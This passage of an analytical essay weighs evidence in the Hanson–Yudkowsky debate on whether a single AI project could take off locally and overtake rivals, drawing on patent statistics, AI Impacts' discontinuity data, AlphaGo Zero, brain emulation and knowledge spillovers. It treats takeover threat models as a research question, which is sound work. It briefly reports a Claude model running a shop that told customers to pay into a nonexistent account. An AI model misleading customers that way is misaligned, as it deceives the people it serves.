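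Economists dispute the shape of the extreme tail of innovation values, which affects how safely we can assume that the next innovation won't be vastly larger than earlier ones. Scherer and his co-authors found that a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of value follows a bell curve, usually fits the data best. In *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, Silverberg and Verspagen used extreme-value statistics, which concentrate on the largest observations. They studied patent citations from the European and US patent offices, patents on CT scanners, and Dutch and British patent owners' own valuations of their patents. They disputed that a lognormal distribution describes the most valuable innovations. Whether it does depends partly on where one takes the tail to begin.

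The largest innovation's share of the total value depends heavily on which distribution the values follow. Among a million innovations whose top tenth hold 88 per cent of the value, as in the German survey, the largest will typically hold less than 1 per cent if the values are lognormal and about 6 per cent if they follow a Pareto distribution throughout. If the Pareto index α is below 1, the largest innovation will on average hold at least 1 − α of the total value, however many others there are. With Harvard's index of 0.71, that minimum would be 29 per cent.

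Heavy tails also make past records less useful for predicting future ones. If two long periods have equally many innovations and values follow a Pareto tail with exponent α, the chance that the second period's largest innovation is at least ten times the first's is 1/(1 + 10^α). This is 3 per cent at α = 1.5, 9 per cent at α = 1, and 17 per cent at α = 0.7. The formula must fail at some size, because no innovation can be worth more than all existing wealth, but a patent worth ten billion marks would still be tiny compared with the world economy. The calculation weakens one of Hanson's replies to Yudkowsky, who had pointed to the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero as a sudden leap. Hanson answered that one big gain should not much change our estimate of how AI progress is distributed, just as one big earthquake does not much change our estimate for earthquakes. He is right if we already know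 the distribution well, but we don't for the largest innovations, so one extreme case can be quite informative.

### Jumps of a century or more

Another approach is to look for sudden jumps in the performance of technologies. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, did this for several years. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports on 37 technological trends, although her summary and the project's main page count 38. The team measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and is now 800. It has made 100 years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers called a jump robust if they judged that it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

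AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) found ten events that caused robust jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. The table combines Grace's descriptions with figures from the investigation.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure, from 13 to 62.5 metres | over 1,000 |
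| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, a 19th-century steamship | Weight, to about five times that of any earlier ship | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude of a projectile, to about 25 miles | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing, to about four times that of the fastest liner | 351 |
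| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight, from about 2 to 4,500 times that of TNT | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Delivery of a weapon, from about 14 hours to 24 minutes between Moscow and New York | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction, from about 30 to over 90 kelvin | 140 |

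Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress can exaggerate its power, because a modest gain can equal centuries of progress when the earlier trend was slow. The superconductor tripled the record temperature, and the flight quadrupled the speed of crossing. A project that quadrupled its resources in one step would gain only two of the 17 doublings it needs. The number of years also depends on which curve the researchers extend. If ship sizes were following a hyperbola, which accelerates towards infinity, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of the trend.

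Some record-setting technologies also brought their owners little benefit. The *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired a small payload and was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Grace found 2 large discontinuities per trend for features of a product, such as a ship's size, compared with 0.3 for all the other measures. This helps Hanson's case because his argument is about overall ability to compete.

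The frequency of large jumps fits his argument less well. About 32 per cent of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, and on average such jumps accounted for 14 per cent of the progress in a trend. AI Impacts calls its counts a loose upper bound, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Even so, Grace wrote that large discontinuities were more common than she had previously thought. She also noticed that they often accompany a lasting change in the growth rate. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. A jump may therefore signal faster progress to come, though Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

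In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson recalled a data series on the best locomotives since about 1800. He said progress was not exactly smooth, but the biggest jumps made up a small fraction of the total. He added that big ideas depend on many smaller ones, which also smooths out progress. His account is compatible with large jumps contributing an average of 14 per cent of total progress in trends picked for their jumpiness.

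In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts starts from the rate of jumps across all technologies and asks whether there is any reason to think they are more likely with artificial general intelligence. It found none of the arguments convincing, but considers the question open. One argument is that a developer who has built one advanced system can quickly run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software, and that each new copy normally replaces a slightly worse program, so copying can only amplify a jump that has some other cause.

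Another argument is that the first system of a new type might immediately score highly on a measure nobody had tracked before. The reply is that people would already have been making progress on a broader version of any important measure. For example, a machine that suddenly transformed the economy would also cause a jump in the ability to turn resources into profit. This is a good argument against jumps that appear only in a newly defined measure, but it doesn't show that the broader measure will rise smoothly.

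I would also not repeat AI Impacts' description of the general rate of large jumps as "extremely low". When the group wrote that, it had verified only about five jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. It later counted 20 robust ones, and ten of the events behind them caused jumps of more than a century. The historical record suggests that a large jump in AI would be unusual, but not extraordinarily so.

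### Hanson's citation test

In his 2018 post, Hanson proposed using citations to check whether AI research is exceptionally lumpy. If a field advances through a few huge discoveries, its citations should be concentrated on a few papers. He quoted a review in the journal *Science* reporting that citations in most disciplines follow the same approximately lognormal curve once each paper's count is divided by the average for its discipline and year. Hanson therefore asked whether machine learning departs from this curve. He predicted that recent citations in the field would not be much lumpier than those in most fields through history, and said that a clear departure could change his mind.

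To his credit, Hanson named an observation that would count against his view. He soon saw a problem with the test and added it to the post. Citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field instead of its absolute size. If advances of the same rank always attract a similar share of citations, a field with enormous breakthroughs will have the same citation curve as one with tiny ones. Hanson thought that this would be surprising and asked for clear evidence that fields differ in lumpiness.

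The difficulty seems more serious than he allowed, because the more similar the curves are across fields, the less we can learn from them about any one field. Fields as different as mathematics and medicine produce nearly the same curve. One explanation is that discoveries come in the same range of sizes everywhere. Another is that the curve reflects how academics cite each other. The *Science* review leans towards the second explanation, since it describes a model in which highly cited papers tend to attract more citations, with age and appeal also having an effect.

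Three days later Hanson suggested that the distributions of patent values and citations might be more directly relevant, and asked whether they were more unequal in computer science and AI than in other subjects. Scherer and his co-authors did find a difference of this kind, with returns less concentrated for new drugs than for patents. But they suspect this is partly because several patents often protect one drug. Anyone comparing fields would therefore first have to make sure they were counting similar things.

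In the 2019 interview, Hanson still relied on the general pattern. He conceded that lumpiness might vary between fields "in some more fundamental sense" but gave no separate figures for machine learning. He described AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, as a lump, but one within the range computing had produced over the previous 70 years. His prediction about citations may well be correct, but that would be weak evidence because both sides could expect smooth citations.

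### When steady work gives a sudden result

A reader commented under Hanson's 2018 post that many small innovations can add up to one large jump, which counting them separately would miss. Before the first nuclear bomb, many improvements each added nothing to the maximum yield of a nuclear device, but together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons of TNT.

Grace names several features that may explain the jump. Physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, which releases far more energy than any chemical reaction. By the time governments understood that a bomb was possible, a huge effort to build one was already worthwhile, and the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material, and a smaller amount doesn't explode. The example is good evidence that results can come suddenly, but because the team had the resources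 of a large state, it is weak evidence that a small project could achieve them.

Thresholds explain some of the other jumps too. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909, but it could not cross an ocean, so it did not affect the transatlantic record. Aeroplanes then improved for years in speed and range. Once their range reached about 1,600 miles, all the earlier gains in speed counted towards the record at once. Several teams were preparing to fly in 1919, partly because the *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize, so the jump did not leave Alcock and Brown, who crossed first, far ahead of the others.

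Grace points out that an observer could have predicted the jump that intercontinental missiles brought, since rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes and had to reach an enormous speed to cross an ocean. Competitors who can see progress towards a threshold have both the warning and the motive to prepare, which makes a long lead less likely. Nuclear weapons came with much less warning because the underlying physics was new.

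AI Impacts also has an economic reason to expect value for money to improve more smoothly than technical performance. If a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres a second, manufacturers will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers get a much better gun but pay much more for it, so value for money hardly jumps. The group cites nuclear weapons, which were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives for the same power, but admits that the evidence is weak.

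The theory works best when everybody can see the threshold and compete to reach it. Cost per ton of explosive is also a doubtful measure of the bomb's importance. A government that can destroy a city with a single aircraft has a capability that cheaper TNT would not provide, and it may be willing to pay almost anything to have that capability first.

AI Impacts doubts that AI would cause a jump by becoming slightly better than people at work they now do, because people differ widely in skill and machines will overtake them at different tasks at different times. This argument is persuasive for AI systems that improve skill by skill. Brain emulation is different, because a copy of a working brain would have all of a person's skills at once.

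### Brain emulation as Hanson's own exception

In "Emulations Go Foom", a post from his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson says that a brain emulation would have little direct value if it cost more to run than a person's wage, but that exclusive rights to one that cost less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. That is large even relative to the world economy, so his own example is an exception to the narrower claim that his argument needs. His case against a local takeoff from emulation therefore has to rely on competition.

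Hanson expects dozens of groups to try to emulate a brain once a project with a 1 per cent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. He expects most to fail within a decade and show the others what to avoid. He can't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he doubts the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The leader would then try to make its emulation cheaper. Hanson expects gains of several orders of magnitude to come easily at first and then become hard to find, with a few key insights but most of the progress from many small improvements. The first team to emulate a brain might not be the first to sell emulations or to make them really cheap.

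Yudkowsky thought Hanson was granting too much, because engineers who could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane would understand it well enough to make it smarter as well. Hanson answered that the gains were relative to a first emulation that would probably copy the brain in needless detail. Still, a thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, and in this scenario the second-best team is several months behind. The gain is in the cost of running minds, not in total power, but it is far larger than any in the patent data.

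Carl Shulman asked what the leading team would do with that gain. As soon as an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, the project can stop hiring people and run copies of its own best staff. Computing hardware then limits its research, where previously the supply of experts did. Shulman described the process by three quantities: s, the researcher-years already spent on improving the design; h, the amount of hardware; and e, the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Research accumulates at the rate

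ds/dt = h · e(s)

Better design raises e, which adds researchers, who improve the design further. Steady doubling requires e to rise with s in a very specific way. If e rises much less than that, improvement becomes very slow. Shulman argued that the same research would cause an explosion if it had ten times the hardware, and that a government could provide that hardware by handing over a large part of its country's server farms.

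The equation supports him only in part. With h fixed, ten times the hardware makes the project follow the same path ten times faster. Whether the path bends upwards or flattens depends on e(s), which is what Hanson and Shulman disagree about. Hanson claims that easy gains soon run out, meaning that e(s) flattens.

Hanson replied that making emulations gives a firm no special advantage in making cheaper ones. A firm that uses an emulated researcher itself gives up the income from renting that researcher out, so the researcher's true cost is the market price, and anyone else with money can hire researchers too. Yudkowsky objected that the leader gets its researchers at wholesale prices while others pay retail. Hanson thought that if this were a big advantage, firms would generally join together to buy from each other at cost, but real conglomerates tend to be inefficient. James Miller added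 that a rival with good prospects could borrow the money it needed.

These replies assume that emulated researchers are for sale. Shulman's leader has a reason not to sell them, since it would lose sole control of a design that no law could reliably protect. Until it does sell, rivals may be unable to buy the researchers they need, however much money they have. The year's lead that Hanson allows is therefore crucial. If the leader's researchers ran a thousand times faster than people, they would experience a thousand years of work before the nearest rival caught up. But they would not have a thousand years of new experiments in the outside world to draw on, and they would gain little from the time if the easy improvements had already run out.

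## Whether intelligence has a simple core

Unlike a brain emulation, ordinary software could gain a full set of skills at once only if most skills depend on the same few principles. One discovery could then improve everything a system does, and the project that made it might get far ahead of its rivals. If general ability instead consists of thousands of separate skills, developers have to improve them one by one, which is too much work for any single project.

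Suppose a system has 1,000 modules, each of which does one kind of mental job. Each task uses 300 of them, and the result is the sum of their quality. If a project doubles the quality of ten modules, the average task uses three of them, so its result improves by 1 per cent. A discovery that doubled the quality of all 1,000 would double the result of every task.

### Hanson's case for many modules

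Hanson thinks "intelligence" is just a name for doing well at many mental tasks. In his view, evolution filled the human brain with well-honed modules, and programmers have spent more than seventy years slowly building modules for computers. He guesses that a system with broad abilities needs thousands of good modules, and that improving so many would take far more innovation than a project the size of the Manhattan Project could produce.

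People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a general factor, g. Hanson argues that this would happen even if the modules were independent, because most tasks use many of them. In the example above, two tasks that each use a random 300 of the 1,000 modules share about 90. If the quality of each module varies independently from person to person, the correlation between the two tasks is about 90/300, or 0.3, without any common core. g is therefore compatible with both views. Similarly, AI systems whose scores on different tests rise together need not have a common core.

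Hanson also draws on his nine years as an AI researcher. He never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another, and he found that getting many details right mattered more. But he left the field in the mid-1990s, long before neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting millions or billions of numerical parameters) became the main approach to AI.

In 2008, in his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson defended Cyc as a reasonable project, though it was built on an extreme view of how much knowledge matters. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had earlier built Eurisko, a program that improved its own rules, and had concluded from it that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Cyc therefore employed people to enter common-sense facts by hand until the system knew enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson argued that if knowledge was anywhere near as important as Lenat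 thought, serious AI projects would want to import Cyc's knowledge.

Yudkowsky answered that almost all of Cyc's knowledge was fake. He proposed replacing every English word in a program with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, but Cyc would have little left beyond some simple mathematics. Hanson objected that people would fail the test too, since nobody could hold a conversation if every word they spoke or heard were random.

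Cyc did not become the foundation that Hanson thought it might be. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Lenat's team had been entering facts for 31 years and was only then declaring the system ready for practical use. Companies later built general-purpose language models that acquired their facts from training on ordinary writing, without the large stock of hand-entered facts that Lenat expected a machine to need before it could learn by reading.

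### Humans, chimpanzees and culture

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a core comes from evolution. Chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of our DNA, by his figure, and their brains have much the same overall structure, but nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. He infers that a modest improvement in architecture can enormously increase ability across many fields at once.

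In *Surprised by Brains*, a post from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky imagines two observers arguing about early humans. The sceptic expects chimpanzees to be 95 per cent as good as humans at trading ideas. The believer suggests several reasons why they might fall much further behind. For example, learning might compound during childhood, or thought might have a threshold, so that lacking a single part leaves a mind far less capable. Yudkowsky admits that the analogy proves nothing, but uses it to show how absurd the actual outcome would have sounded beforehand.

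Hanson accepts that the human brain brought a huge change, but he attributes the change to culture. He argues that human brain modules differ only slightly from those of other primates, but that the difference was enough to let people pass on what they learned and accumulate knowledge. He regards this as a one-time gain. A comment under *Surprised by Brains* adds that early humans had no way to pass an improved brain to chimpanzees, so the improvement could spread only as humans spread. Later inventions could also spread by imitation and conversation, which limited how far their first owners got ahead.

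Research on cultural evolution supports Hanson. In *What Makes Us Smart*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) trace much of human ability to culture and to institutions, such as science and law, that help groups reason better than their members would alone. Hanson's own growth figures also fit his view, since foragers had human brains but their economy barely grew.

The biological change was larger than the DNA figure suggests, though. The human brain is about three times as heavy as a chimpanzee's, and *A natural history of the human mind* (Sherwood, Subiaul and Zawidzki, 2008) describes substantial changes in its size and organisation since the two lines separated. This weakens Yudkowsky's inference that a small change had a huge effect. It also makes culture harder for Hanson to treat as a separate cause, because people need an unusual brain to absorb so much of it.

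Shulman offers a third explanation in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the transcript of an online discussion. Primates can add neurons with less extra brain mass than rodents can. Brain mass grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.6 among rodents, but only about 1.1 among primates, so a brain with ten times as many neurons would be about 40 times as heavy in a rodent and about 13 times as heavy in a primate. The human cerebral cortex has about three times as many neurons as an elephant's, even though the elephant's cortex weighs twice as much. Shulman leans towards the view that differences in ability come mainly from brain size, experience and what the animal is motivated to learn, although he says the biological evidence doesn't settle it.

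By the time of that discussion, Yudkowsky had come to date the key innovation much earlier. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, summarised his view as being that it came between dinosaurs and the early primates or birds, and let their brains scale up better. She asked why the equivalent step in AI should still lie ahead, when it might already have come with neural networks in the 1960s or with backpropagation, the standard method of training them, in the 1980s.

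Cotra's question weakens the case for a local takeoff more than the case for a simple core. If researchers published the core decades ago, intelligence could still have a simple core, but every project can use it, so it gives none of them an advantage. Yudkowsky's argument for a local takeoff then depends on one project being the first to find another insight of similar importance.

### AlphaGo Zero

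Go is a board game in which two players surround territory with black and white stones. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, built a series of Go programs called AlphaGo. One of them beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying any human games.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how it worked. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability p for each possible move, together with an estimate v of who will win. The program then searches ahead from that position, using the network as a guide, and arrives at a better set of probabilities, π. It plays a whole game against itself in this way and records the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's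 parameters θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those found by the search, and the third penalises large parameters. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

AlphaGo Zero used no human games, no hand-chosen features of the position, and none of the quick trial games that earlier versions played out to judge a position. It also merged two networks into one. After 36 hours of training it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, which had trained for several months, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 in a match. DeepMind later trained a larger network for 40 days. The table gives that network's strength on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games.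 TPUs are Google's AI chips and GPUs are graphics chips.

| Program | Used human games | Hardware when playing | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side, and he later called it strong evidence against Hanson. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to protect the world against rapid gains in AI, but AlphaGo Zero played better than its predecessors without using centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson had also expected AI systems to need specialised parts from many companies, but one laboratory had built a simple system that outsiders could not easily copy. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating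 a professional to playing far beyond human level, without any AI improving its own design.

The test results support him on architecture. DeepMind compared four network designs by training them on the same games. Switching to a residual network, a design that makes very deep networks easier to train, added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks added about 600 more. A lead of 600 points means winning about 97 per cent of games. Hanson said he had never seen an architecture make so much difference, but these two changes did. However, researchers at Microsoft had already published the residual network, so about half of this gain came from the kind of shared progress Hanson describes.

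The ratings offer less support for Yudkowsky's point about discarding human knowledge. AlphaGo Master used essentially the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero, but with human games and hand-chosen features. Its rating was already more than three-quarters of the way from AlphaGo Lee's to AlphaGo Zero's. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it suggests that most of the improvement came from a better method and that giving up the human data mattered less.

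AlphaGo Zero also needed a great deal of experience and hardware. It played 4.9 million games in its first three days, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that is more than 12 years of computing time, and fitting it into three days would have required about 1,500 machines like the four-TPU machine used in the matches. Silver and colleagues write that people built up their knowledge of Go from millions of games over thousands of years, so the program apparently needed about as many games as humanity did but played them much faster.

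It could do this because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, which nobody can do for a drug trial or a new market. Yudkowsky foresaw this answer and suggested that Hanson's side was now relying on a new assumption, that even a very fast AI could not quickly learn some facts about the rest of the world. He asked people to write the assumption down and watch for signs that it was wrong. The request is fair, but the assumption is also quite plausible, because many experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks.

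Hanson replied that programmers have long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. He had never claimed that we already had all such tools, only that doing the whole economy's work would take complicated combinations of them. *Truth From Zero?* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a successor announced less than two months after AlphaGo Zero, which could learn any two-player strategy game from the rules, given plenty of hardware. That range is broad for a game-playing program but still very narrow compared with the range of tasks in an economy.

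The following year, Hanson compared AlphaGo Zero to a single big earthquake and conceded that two big gains in a row would be stronger evidence. How much one event should change our confidence depends on how sure we were before. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that AI progress is smooth, and thinks a leap this large had a 5 per cent chance of happening if progress is smooth and a 30 per cent chance if it is lumpy. Their confidence in smooth progress should fall to 60 per cent after one leap and to 20 per cent after a second, independent one. One leap should make little difference only to someone who was already almost certain that progress is smooth. If they started at 99 per cent, their confidence would fall to 94 per cent after the first leap and 73 per cent after the second.

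It is hard to say what would count as the second leap. The computer scientist Satinder Singh, in *A big step for AI*, ranked AlphaGo Zero itself among the biggest advances of its kind. In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo later wrote that many of the same points applied to OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. They too combined a simple, standard architecture with a lot of computing power and beat more specialised programs. They are a much better test of Hanson's view than AlphaGo Zero, because they can do many kinds of work.

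### Drexler's separate services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, reached a conclusion similar to Hanson's by a different argument. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, pictured advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translating, designing or testing, which together could eventually do everything a general mind could. One service would be developing new services, so AI could speed up AI research across many separate systems without any one of them rewriting itself. Agents with their own goals would be one kind of product among others.

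Hanson discussed the report in *How Lumpy AI Services?* and pointed out that Drexler's argument was about task lumpiness, the degree to which many tasks are best done by one large system, while Hanson's own was about the lumpiness of innovation. Either kind of lumpiness can occur without the other. AlphaGo Zero was a large innovation that performed one narrow task. A single system could also do most of the world's office work and still improve in small steps, with several companies each selling such a system.

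The critics Hanson quotes mostly expected tasks to be lumpy. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought separate services would come first because they need less computing power. But he expected a single agent to do better at most tasks once someone could build one, since in deep learning, training one system on a whole problem had repeatedly worked better than dividing the problem up by hand. Another critic argued that many complex tasks don't split neatly, and that merging services that need similar abilities would be more efficient. The blogger Peter McCluskey was partly persuaded by Drexler, but worried about delay. If people had to check every sub-task in a search for a cancer cure, the cure might come hours or months later than from one agent working alone.

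Hanson replied that even the best machine-learning systems of the day had a lot of internal structure, and that larger ones would need more. He compared his critics' expectations with old predictions that capitalism would end in a few giant firms. But one company could own a system with a lot of internal structure, so his reply doesn't show that separate companies will supply the parts.

### What general-purpose language models show

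Hanson said in 2017 that the best evidence on whether intelligence has a simple core would be the complexity of the strongest and broadest systems people build. Language models now provide that evidence. Their core code is simple enough for a programmer to write in a few hundred lines, though training a model on thousands of chips takes far more engineering. The trained model is complex and can be enormous. V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released at the end of 2024, has 671 billion parameters.

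The detail that Hanson thought necessary does exist, but a single training method, predicting the next piece of text, produced it without people having to invent each part. This contradicts one step in his argument, that a system with thousands of skills needs thousands of inventors to supply them.

The method depends on accumulated human knowledge, as Hanson would expect. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A person reading eight hours a day would need more than 3,000 lifetimes of 80 years to read that much. In 2008 Hanson thought a lone project would have too much knowledge to gather, but within fifteen years companies were collecting a large part of the public written record and training on it in a few months. Because their rivals could collect the same text, it gave none of them much of a lead. Knowledge that people have never written down or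 keep private is still hard to gather, as are the results of experiments nobody has done yet.

In January 2025 DeepSeek reported an experiment that resembles AlphaGo Zero. It took a version of V3 trained only to predict text and trained it further by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer could check, without showing it any worked solutions. The model's success rate on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. A simple method again produced a large gain, which favours Yudkowsky. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, however, the model had already learned from trillions of words of human writing.

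At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, a general method replaced a specialised one within a year. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard with two systems built for mathematics, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. In 2025 a version of its general-purpose Gemini model read the problems in English and reached gold-medal standard. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental general-purpose model. Shah's argument predicted this change, which also counts against Drexler's favoured approach of building broad ability mainly by combining narrow skills.

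General training can also make automation arrive in a lump. Suppose it costs $10 million to train a separate system for each of 1,000 tasks, or $1 billion to train a general model that can then learn any of the tasks for $100,000. A company that spends $1 billion on separate systems automates 100 tasks, while one that spends it on the general model automates none. With another $100 million, the first company can automate ten more tasks and the second can automate all 1,000. Real models have become more general with each generation, which spreads this lump over several years. But Drexler's services increasingly share a few general models, so automation has turned out lumpier than he expected.

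AI systems' abilities have remained uneven, which is some evidence against the idea that intelligence has a very simple core. Even within Go, AlphaGo Zero was slow to understand ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn almost at once. In 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in the company's office for about a month. The model could write software well, but it ran the shop at a loss. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

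Later that year, Anthropic reported that the shop had mostly stopped losing money. The company had switched to newer models, which probably helped with every part of the job. It had also added better tools for tracking stock and customers, and made the model follow a checklist before quoting a price. The tools and the checklist would fit Hanson's view of innovation, in which people find particular weaknesses and fix them one at a time. Having to do this would slow a project trying to overtake the world more if the weaknesses were in skills it needs for research or self-defence than if they were in shopkeeping, which it could do without.

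## How gains spread between projects

Hanson pointed out in a 2023 post on Overcoming Bias that a project that fixed its own weaknesses would still have to stop rivals from copying the fixes while it grew. Knowledge passes between firms in at least six ways, and a determined project could block some of them far more easily than others.

### Sales, papers and people

Selling a product lets buyers use an innovation without necessarily showing them how it works. A company that offers an AI model over the internet sends out answers but keeps the model's parameters on its own computers. The model makes its customers more productive, and these may include rival developers who use it to write their own software. The company can ban competitors from using the product, but it has to identify them first. It can also keep the product to itself, but then it loses the income from sales.

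Sellers usually keep only part of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2.2 per cent of the total benefit of technological advances between 1948 and 2001, counting only profit above the normal return on capital. Studies of particular innovations compare rates of return instead, and the gap between private and social gains looks smaller. Edwin Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, describes 17 mostly routine industrial innovations, for which the median return was 25 per cent to the firm and 56 per cent to society. Two consultancies did similar studies of 20 innovations each. One found median returns of 36 per cent to the firm and 70 per cent to society, and the other found 24 and 99 per cent.

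None of this shows that rivals catch up, because much of the benefit goes to customers as lower prices or better products. An innovator that keeps 2 per cent of the benefit can still be far ahead of every competitor. A firm's research helps others that work on similar technology, but it also takes sales from firms with similar products. In 2013, Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen tried to separate these two effects among American companies. They found that the help outweighed the harm, and that society's return on the research was at least twice the firm's own. This average is little evidence, though, about a firm that is trying hard to stop its research from spreading.

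Publication spreads methods as well as results. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how long ideas take to spread in the United States. The most common delay was 3.3 years for science passing between firms and 4.8 years for the same firms' technology. Journals and patent offices are slow, so the ideas probably travelled faster than the citations. Publication is the easiest channel to block, since a project can stop publishing. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training compute, and gave competition as one of the reasons.

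People who change employers bring knowledge that published papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Anthropic's founders, for example, had worked at OpenAI. California generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so AI companies there rely on high pay and confidentiality agreements to keep this knowledge from spreading. They can also limit what each employee knows, but this slows their own research.

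Information about new technology leaked fairly quickly even in the 1980s. Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms and found that rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. The details of the product or process itself generally leaked within about a year.

Some firms deliberately share know-how with rivals. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, Eric von Hippel interviewed managers at American steel minimills. The four largest companies all traded production know-how. Two of them, Chaparral and Nucor, had developed major improvements of their own. A project that kept its know-how secret would have little to offer in such trades.

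### Copying the product itself

Competitors can also take a product apart, or build something equivalent without learning how the original worked. Mansfield and his colleagues asked firms about 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, imitation cost about 65 per cent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 per cent as long. No imitator had yet appeared for 14 of the products, so the figures for those 14 are the innovators' estimates.

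Imitation costs varied widely around the average. About half of the products cost either less than 40 per cent or more than 90 per cent as much to imitate as to develop, and about one in seven cost the imitator at least as much as the innovator. In these expensive cases, the innovator often had know-how from related products, which no patent described. Such know-how could also protect an AI project for a while, especially if its advantage came from many small tricks rather than one idea that a paper could explain.

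Patents protected the innovators less than one might expect. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) describes the conflict that patent law tries to settle: firms need to earn enough from an innovation to make it worthwhile, but consumers gain more if competitors can imitate and improve it. In Mansfield's sample, rivals had imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years. A patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11 per cent (about 30 per cent for drugs, but only 7 per cent for electronics and machinery). For two unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper, because the firm would have had to disclose secret information. American manufacturers later relied much more on secrecy to protect new products than they had in the early 1980s.

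An AI company can block most reverse engineering by guarding its model against theft and running it only on its own computers, so that customers never get a copy to take apart as they could a drug or a machine. But a rival can still question the model and train its own system on the answers, a technique called distillation. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University used 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model to turn a small model from Meta into Alpaca, which followed instructions much as the OpenAI model did. They spent less than $600.

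Copying a stronger model was harder than Alpaca made it look. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but little of its factual knowledge or general ability. Distillation seems to work best when the follower already has a strong model and wants a specific skill. Developers take it seriously. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A seller can limit the damage by hiding the model's working, checking who its customers are and cutting off suspicious accounts, but customers still see the answers and can train on them.

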